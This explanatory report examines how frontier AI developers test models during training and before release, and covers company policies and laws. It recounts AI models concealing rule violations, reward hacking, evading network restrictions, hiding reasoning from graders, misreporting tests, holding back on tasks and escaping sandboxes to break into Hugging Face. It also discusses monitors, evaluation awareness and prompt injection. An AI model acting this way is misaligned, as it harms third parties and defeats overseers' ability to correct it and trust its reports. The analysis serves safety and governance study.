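Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a short test. Anthropic estimates that early versions concealed violations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, a test with 5,000 conversations would have a 5 percent chance of including at least one case. A tester would need about 300,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95 percent. Anthropic's entire assessment, which lasted much longer than the 24-hour review, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of conversations.

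The worst incidents came in long sessions on networked computers, and the AI model that runs the automated audit cannot easily simulate such sessions, so more audit conversations would not have solved the problem. Keeping the testing group small reduced the risk but also meant that the model was tested on fewer kinds of work. The 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for the most obvious failures. Anthropic later concluded that it should have rehearsed its tests on an even earlier snapshot, to leave time to fix the tests themselves.

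Another weakness of replaying old requests is that staff wrote them for less capable models. Anthropic observes that people give a more capable model more freedom and watch it less closely, so its actual work soon differs from the recorded work.

The tests were also designed to measure how inclined the model was to misbehave, and by that standard even the early versions looked safer than Opus 4.6. The extra risk came from what the model could do and how people used it. Suppose a new model fails half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it three times as many unsupervised tasks and each failure does twice as much harm. Total harm then triples, even though the model scores better on every test of its inclinations.

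### What monitoring of training had hinted at

Similar behaviour had already appeared many times during RL training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records from much of the training. Software based on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised each record and rated how surprising or worrying it was, and researchers read summaries at many points during training.

The software detected that the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut to the answer. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. The model used the same technique as in the escape test that was publicised later. Telling it not to do such things did not always stop it.

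At the reported rates, a sample of 300,000 episodes would contain about 600 cases of the model gaining extra access and about 30 successful attempts to get around network restrictions. Some of these may have come from training after February 24, but the researchers evidently had plenty of examples. Anthropic explains that it was unclear how the behaviour would carry over to real use. A shortcut that is harmless in an isolated training exercise can expose credentials on a company network.

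Before RL begins, Anthropic also checks the training tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating, according to its risk update. It found and fixed many faulty tasks but missed others, and the model trained on those. Anthropic has not measured what share of the loopholes it catches.

It is also unclear how much the monitoring of training misses. Anthropic tested the monitor on known kinds of bad behaviour. Three days after publishing the risk update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this test had covered only one key component of the system. A monitor that misses some cases can still reveal that a behaviour exists, but estimates of how often the behaviour occurs may be too low.

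### Changes to training and release

Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents, and some of the most effective changes came after the versions that caused the severe ones. Anthropic reports no severe misbehaviour of this kind in the final version, although that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Staff complained most often that the model kept working on a task when it should have stopped and waited for a person. Anthropic also extended its automated audit, wrote new tests for destructive actions, and added protections against sharing confidential data on public web pages.

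The strength of the finding that the final version never clearly concealed a violation depends on how much staff had used that version. If one record in a million contained such a case, a search of 300,000 records would have a 74 percent chance of finding none. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million records with no cases.

Tests of Mythos Preview's hacking skills were much more conclusive. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, it succeeded on 83 percent of tasks, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6. An early snapshot was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which the outside partners who ran the test estimated would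 take an expert more than 10 hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated test computer.

Because these results showed a dangerous skill, Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Staff had already been using it for six weeks.

The hacking tests succeeded where the behavioural tests failed partly because it is easier to show that a model can do something than that it won't. A tester needs only one success to show that a model can attack a network, and can keep trying with better tools, so a day of testing can provide good evidence of that ability. A day of testing can provide only weak evidence that a model won't do something reckless, because the tester would have to rule it out in every situation where people might use the model.

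### Newer Claude models

Similar problems appeared when Anthropic staff used Mythos 5. The model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly, and claimed to have tested some work end to end when it had not. It also tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic cites these examples as evidence that the model cannot replace its researchers. They also show why a company shouldn't rely on a model's own account of work that includes safety tests.

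Mythos 5 was also worse than Mythos Preview in some respects. One test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Without safeguards, attacks through a web browser succeeded in 29.7 percent of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview. Anthropic's existing safeguards lowered the rate for Mythos 5 to 6.5 percent, and the company then developed better ones that stopped every attack in the test.

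Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Internal monitoring had again caught rare cases in which the model worked around safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published two months later, describes engineers using the new model before release on software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

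Human trials of Mythos 5.2 showed another gradual improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the participants' biology reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's threshold for help with new biological weapons. But he wants to know what result would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

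Any testing scheme built on small comparisons has a serious weakness. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer can accept every step without ever deciding how far is too far. Setting a numerical limit in advance would force that decision, although a badly chosen limit could stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

### Models that recognise a test

Newer models also recognise tests more often, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. They counted a conversation only if those signs were connected to a substantive choice by the model. In the automated audit, 43 percent of conversations met this criterion,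 up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of conversations. That measure counted these conversations whether or not this affected the model's choices, so it can't be compared directly with the later measures.

cheema objects that the figures don't show how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. The size of the effect on test results depends on which conversations the model recognises. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it doesn't treat the situation as a test and never when it does. If it recognises 43 percent of tests at random, the audit will measure a rate of 0.57 percent, a little over half the true one. That would be a tolerable error. But if it recognises exactly the scenarios that would tempt it to do something dangerous,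 the measured rate could be zero.

In the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, testers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and ran the audit again, to check whether that recognition was improving its behaviour. Worse behaviour the second time would suggest that the ordinary results were too good, but it wouldn't prove that the model had been acting for the testers, because suppressing those signals may also disturb other parts of the model.

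### Behaviour that changes during reinforcement learning

RL can change a model's behavior as well as its capabilities. For example, Anthropic found that grader awareness, in which the model reasons about how its work will be scored, increased during the training of Mythos 5. It was more common in some coding exercises than in others, and less common in settings that resembled real use.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to detect when it is reasoning about its grader. In a few training episodes of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evidence in the model's internals that it was reasoning about the grader without writing this down. In one episode, it was reasoning about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

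Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, studied how one bad habit learned in RL can lead to others. Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests, and in some cases it sabotaged code for safety research. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but problems remained when the model worked as an agent.

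The researchers found they could largely prevent the wider misbehaviour with a method called inoculation prompting. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in that exercise. It still learned to cheat but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere, presumably because it no longer associated the cheating with breaking rules. Anthropic used this method as a backup when it trained Mythos Preview, according to its risk update.

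The study shows that harmful behaviour can spread from a flaw in training tasks, but not that it usually does. The researchers deliberately gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks with loopholes. Anthropic reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. It adds that this result is limited evidence about Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in the study.

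The source of a bad habit affects when a developer that tests snapshots can detect it. If a training task rewards the habit directly, signs should appear in the reinforcement learning records. Other habits come from pretraining and survive the later stages, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. A habit can also develop from many examples that each look harmless, so that no single record would reveal it. Monitoring training can catch habits that a task rewards directly, but the other two kinds require behavioural tests of the model.

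A model might also secretly hold back on work it objects to. If it did this on a test of weapons knowledge, the developer would underestimate what it can do. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or holding back on harmful biology tasks. This happened on a small fraction of the tasks, and the company thinks it did not significantly change its conclusions.

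Holding back is hard to detect with a small test. Suppose a model completes 16 percent of a set of programming tasks, but only 10 percent when the task description gives it a reason to object. A tester would need about 490 independent graded items with each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Tracking the gap across ten RL snapshots would take almost 10,000 graded items. With only 100 items per description, the expected result is 16 successes against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

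## Incidents during training and internal use

In 2026, OpenAI reported three incidents in which unreleased models did things OpenAI had not predicted from its tests, and one test result alarming enough that the company slowed down training. It stopped some of its work each time.

| Event | Stage | How OpenAI found out | What it stopped | For how long | Did tests predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
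| Long-running model, reported July 20 | Limited staff use | Monitoring of that use | Staff access | Not stated | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Test of an unreleased research model | Security alert | The test, all work with the model's family, and RL on models meant for release | Two weeks for the RL | No |
| Astra's hacking skills, August 7 | Tests before release | The tests themselves | Work that did not meet new security rules, and the largest planned RL run | Until August 28 for the large run | Yes |
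| Internet access, September 20 | RL training | Automatic monitoring | The run, then training and evaluation of the most capable models | Until October 1 | No |

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on one task for a very long time and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model to staff for limited, monitored use. According to the report, it sometimes worked around restrictions to finish its tasks, behavior that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

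OpenAI had designed those tests for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation it spent an hour getting past a restriction that had made earlier models give up, which a half-hour test would have missed. Many safeguards also checked one action at a time, although a series of acceptable actions can add up to something the user would never approve.

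OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to remember better. A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it until the user reviews what happened. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor.

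The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same kinds of failure it had built them to catch. The stronger evidence is that, after the pause, OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

Pausing the model could not undo everything, because it had already published one of its results on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. The result was harmless, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

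Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praises the company for pausing and for describing the problems in detail. But he objects that a model that gets around its instructions whenever it can is still misaligned, even if better memory and monitoring make incidents rarer. OpenAI's evidence doesn't resolve this objection, because a drop in incidents could mean either that the model has changed or that it has fewer opportunities to get around its instructions.

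OpenAI published its report on July 20. The same day, it linked another of its models to a break-in at Hugging Face, the company that developed SmolLM3 and hosts models and data for other developers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. One of them was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. In July, while OpenAI was testing this research model's hacking skills, copies of it escaped their isolated environment, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were mainly looking for answers to the test.

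The test measured whether a model could exploit software flaws, not whether it would stay within its limits. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards because they would have hidden part of the model's ability. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than 100-fold. Trying to draw out a model's full ability can therefore make a test more dangerous as well as more informative.

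The difficulty of the test also contributed. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised channel. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Testers need very hard tasks to measure the limits of a capable model, but some of these tasks may have had no solution, and the models rarely gave up.

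OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised channel and reach the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5:** Another alert followed an outage that the agents had caused. OpenAI took the affected service offline and repaired known weaknesses, then resumed testing on July 7.
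- **July 8:** Agents regained internet access. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible.
- **July 19:** A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test. It found the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI stopped the test almost eight weeks after the first sighting and 22 days after staff decided to let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights that decision. The main failure was in passing information on. The staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were communicating through the service, but the leaders of the July 5 response did not realize this was happening or understand why it mattered.

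The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Alan Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, said that letting the agent get that far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" in the sense of behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that the model had malicious goals of its own.

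OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of models in many large RL runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it had not applied this software to the hacking test. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate has the benefit of hindsight, since OpenAI had revised its monitoring before making it. Staff would also have had to act on the alert for it to help, and they did not act on one on June 27.

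The training records also contained warning signs, as they had for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI later reviewed them and found that complex forms of cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

After the discovery, OpenAI took time to find every copy of the model. By July 23, it believed it had shut down all work involving the model's family, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more snapshot that was still in light use. A developer that saves many snapshots for testing and repairs has more copies to track.

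### Astra and the August pauses

OpenAI's planned tests worked better for Astra. On August 7, after several days of new results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking skill. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

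Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before deploying it. At the higher "Critical" level, it also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level.

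OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Separately, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it had stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters until it had checked each kind of work. OpenAI reported on August 18 that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Safety and alignment work moved to the more secure environments first.

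OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and used smaller-scale training and tests to check the models' behaviour. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. A small run can still pose a large risk if it starts from a snapshot of a very capable model.

By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had been applying stricter rules for 25 days before it confirmed the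 Critical level, because it acted when it could no longer rule out the danger.

But OpenAI might have recognised the danger earlier. According to its incident report, another unreleased model from Astra's family gained administrator access to part of the company's own infrastructure on July 19, 19 days before the announcement about Astra. That model had different post-training, and OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

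The intrusion also looks a lot like what the second condition for the Critical level describes, yet OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has placed at that level. This is possibly because many agents had pooled their work over several days, so the attack didn't show what one agent could do alone. A threshold defined for a single agent may miss what many copies can do together, and companies already run many copies when they run thousands of tests at once.

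OpenAI also used the July tasks to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it got stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but the test could have missed rare behaviour, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. In RL, that computing includes generating attempts at tasks but not updating the model. If Ai2 had monitored the final Olmo 3 RL runs at that rate, their total GPU-hours would have risen by about 14 percent. The monitoring software passes suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, which can page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within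 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under the old procedure, staff could let the hacking test continue after an alert without first showing that the alert was false.

### The September pause

On September 20, a research model in an RL run reached the public internet and used a public chatbot, although its task should have given it only a stored copy of the web. For this training, OpenAI had written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the safety case assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

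Only the second assumption held. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports. The model kept running for about two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had given its staff in August to resolve the most serious alerts.

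OpenAI still responded much faster than in July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before it stopped the test. This time, the run ended within about three hours of the breach. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which shared the safeguards that had failed, though not all of them had misbehaved.

The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A pause that covers evaluation also has a downside for safety, because nobody can test what a snapshot can do with tools during that time.

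### The safeguards published in November

OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new training environment. The models found ways to escape from protected virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI could fix those weaknesses, but the variety of routes makes it harder to believe that no others remain.

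*Managing frontier AI risk* divides the safeguards into three stages, with a review each time a model moves to the next:

1. **Research.** Models train in offline environments that OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of. Monitoring stops a job automatically if its model reaches the internet.
2. **Internal deployment.** A model must pass a review before staff can use it. OpenAI then tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
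3. **External deployment.** Another review comes before release, after which OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment among a much larger number of users.

Staff can also order a research job to stop, and its model's output should end within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If monitoring took 15 minutes to detect a breach, as it did in September, and staff used the full 30 minutes to assess the alert, the model would run for about 46 minutes after the breach. If the automatic stop worked, it would run for little more than 15 minutes. The speed of the stop mechanism therefore matters less than whether it works and whether staff hesitate to use it.

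The reviews between stages would probably not have prevented the earlier incidents. The long-running model might have passed a review, since the tests available at the time had missed its behaviour. The Hugging Face intrusion and the September breach happened during research, before any review for staff use. At that stage, safety depends on the isolated environment and the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

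### Other companies and undisclosed incidents

Anthropic's closest equivalent is its account of Mythos Preview, whose early versions also got around restrictions during internal use. Anthropic responded mainly by changing the model's training and did not announce a general pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. This can only apply to severe misbehaviour, because Anthropic's system cards describe models that worked around safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of control.

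Axios also wrote in August that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents. That presumably includes Google DeepMind and Meta, but the report isn't enough to compare the companies, since a "cyber incident" could be anything from a blocked attempt to a break-in. In Scientific American, the AI researcher Philip Torr suggested that some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's longer list of incidents might reflect greater openness, more dangerous practices or both.

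OpenAI's own list of incidents was incomplete for a time. In June, its agents used a public German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this after outside researchers documented it. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company had kept the incident quiet while it dealt with Hugging Face, and that it is now working on rules for disclosing such cases. In August, OpenAI described two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during a test by the AI Security Institute, which had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

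As with abandoned runs, outsiders can count only the cases that became public, so they can't calculate an incident rate. In three of the known cases, people outside OpenAI could notice the problem because the long-running model published something, Hugging Face had its own security team, and the wiki's visitors could read the agents' messages. Outsiders are much less likely to learn about a model that damages only its developer's systems.

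### Whether the warnings came in time

There is a good case that the stages before release worked as intended. OpenAI discovered Astra's hacking skills before the public could use them, delayed parts of its development and release, and planned to limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Internal use revealed the long-running model's behaviour while only a few staff had access. Each failure led to better tests or monitoring, and the company detected the September breach within minutes.

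But a warning before release is too late if the harm happens during development. A model that OpenAI was still studying broke into Hugging Face's real systems, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before an alert led OpenAI to stop the test. OpenAI calls this July incident a "warning shot". The company had seen related behaviour in May and had tightened its safeguards by September, but another model still reached the internet.

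Astra is good evidence that tests before release can give a developer time to act against misuse by the public. For harmful actions by the model itself, the July and September incidents support the more pessimistic reading, because the danger began as soon as a capable model had tools and a weakness to exploit. Safeguards against this have to be in place before the training run or test begins, even for exploratory models. A rule that required tests only before release would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

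## Who can test a model before release, and when

A developer can test its own model at any time, but outside safety researchers need the developer's permission to test any snapshot of it. Company policies and laws set some minimum requirements for the timing of tests. Early company policies tied tests to the progress of training, but current ones mostly tie them to internal use, release or the calendar.

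### Company testing triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to have a numerical trigger for testing. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, required a comprehensive test if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute, so a new training recipe that performs as well as the old one would with four times the compute counts as a fourfold increase, regardless of how much compute the developer actually used.

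Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive test within about a month. Suppose a 100-day pretraining run ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. The run passes the fourfold mark on day 25. If testing takes 30 days, the result arrives on day 55. By then the model has almost nine times the effective compute of the last tested model, and 45 days of training remain. A run that ended at 3.5 times would not trigger a test until the six months were up, unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one.

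The compute trigger was also a poor fit for RL. Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, and it used the six-month trigger for later improvements because it had no way to measure them. A large RL run could therefore add a dangerous skill within weeks without setting off either trigger.

Fixed intervals have drawbacks too. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which gave testers more time but also let a model change more between tests.

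Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this system on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0 instead centres on a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all public models, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Any model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically meets that condition.

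Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model or if a model in internal use is found to meet the risk condition. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic still tests snapshots during training, as it did with Mythos Preview, but these reporting rules don't specify when it must do so.

Outside review comes late in this process. Version 3.0 requires it only if a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The chief executive approves the report before it goes to the company's board, and the reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment, so their verdict could arrive five weeks after the board first sees the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

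Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, lets each report describe the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the full 30 days for its second report, published on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15. If staff started using a model on July 16, Anthropic could leave it until the next report, up to six months later, unless it found that the model's risks significantly exceeded those it had already analysed in public.

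The August report described an unreleased "Model 2", which the public would otherwise probably not have known about and which staff used heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This statement is unusually direct confirmation from a leading company that finished but unreleased models are a routine part of development, but it doesn't include the number of models or the size of the others.

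Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a measure of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Testing only the public models would have understated how much AI could already contribute to Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz also criticises the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, for not requesting an outside review of the report, a power it had gained in April.

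OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies later dropped these numbers.

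OpenAI's revised framework, from April 2025, applies to models it plans to release and to significant internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do. Its "Critical" level still requires safeguards during development, which is why OpenAI restricted work on Astra before release. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches certain capability levels. For levels that involve accelerating AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use.

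OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. Covered models must be tested before deployment. The framework says that risk assessment "may" also take place during development and that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, but it requires neither. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

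The calendar rules mostly govern when a company must publish or review its findings, and a company can satisfy them without having tested a model at any particular point in training. There is still a reasonable case for dropping the old triggers, since effective compute is hard to measure and is a poor guide to what a model can do with new tools, while a calendar is easier to check.

### Mythos Preview and the February risk report

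The dispute over Mythos Preview shows how much the wording of these policies matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says it covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally. An appendix says none of the internal-only models had capabilities beyond those of Opus 4.6. Yet staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic later described Mythos Preview as "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6.

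Readers asked publicly whether the report should have covered the new model. If Anthropic published the report before giving staff access to the model, the statement about internal models may have been correct at the time. But the company had good reason to expect that statement to become outdated almost immediately, since the 24-hour review had just cleared the model for staff use. Version 3.0 also let Anthropic decide whether an internal model posed enough extra risk to belong in the report.

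*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* examines the two duties to publish an analysis between reports. Anthropic published its analysis on April 7, when it announced the model, but many of its launch partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. If their access was a public deployment, the analysis was late.

The policy did not define "public deployment." One commenter argued that the term naturally means a release any member of the public can use, and Mythos Preview never had one. Others replied that Anthropic's system card cited the public-deployment rule when explaining its analysis of the model. If limited access for partners counted as public deployment on April 7, it is hard to see why the limited access partners had a few weeks earlier did not.

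The charge about internal use is weaker. Staff had been using the model for 42 days when the analysis appeared on April 7, but the 30-day period starts only when Anthropic determines that a model meets the risk condition. The analysis was on time if Anthropic made that determination on or after March 8, and the policy set no deadline for making it. Anthropic also judged the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers disagreed about whether such an increase is "significant".

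Nobody in that discussion spoke for Anthropic, so its reading of the rules is unclear. Later versions of the policy settle part of the question for the future, in the company's favour. With a coverage date, a report published on February 24 could describe the situation in late January and omit a model that staff started using on the day of publication. Version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment in its reporting rules or set a deadline for Anthropic to assess an internal model.

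### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the earliest legal duty. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes at 10^25 FLOP. The developer must do this "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or the developer knows that it will. A steady 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would reach the threshold on day 10, and a developer that had planned the run would know earlier that it would. The Commission can therefore learn of a large model months before its release, but a notification contains no test results and gives outsiders no access to the model.

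The Act also requires developers of such models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. Its signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to lighter tests "at appropriate trigger points" throughout its life. They may define those points by training compute, time, stage of development or who has access.

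The Code comes closer than any other current rule to requiring tests of snapshots, but it lets the developer choose the trigger points. OpenAI's governance framework gives two examples, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, and neither is a set point in training. The Code also expects outside evaluators to take part in most full assessments, with exceptions when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

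It is unclear whether the Act covers models that never reach the market. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to an exploratory research model, but that would be harder to argue for a model that writes the code or training data behind a commercial product.

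California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use of its frontier models". These summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule.

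SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests or give outside testers a right of access, and the quarterly summaries are exempt from public records requests. Mythos Preview went from first staff use to limited release in 42 days, so a model could complete that phase between two summaries.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and as later amended, it will take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could then learn quickly about an incident during development, but only after something has gone wrong.

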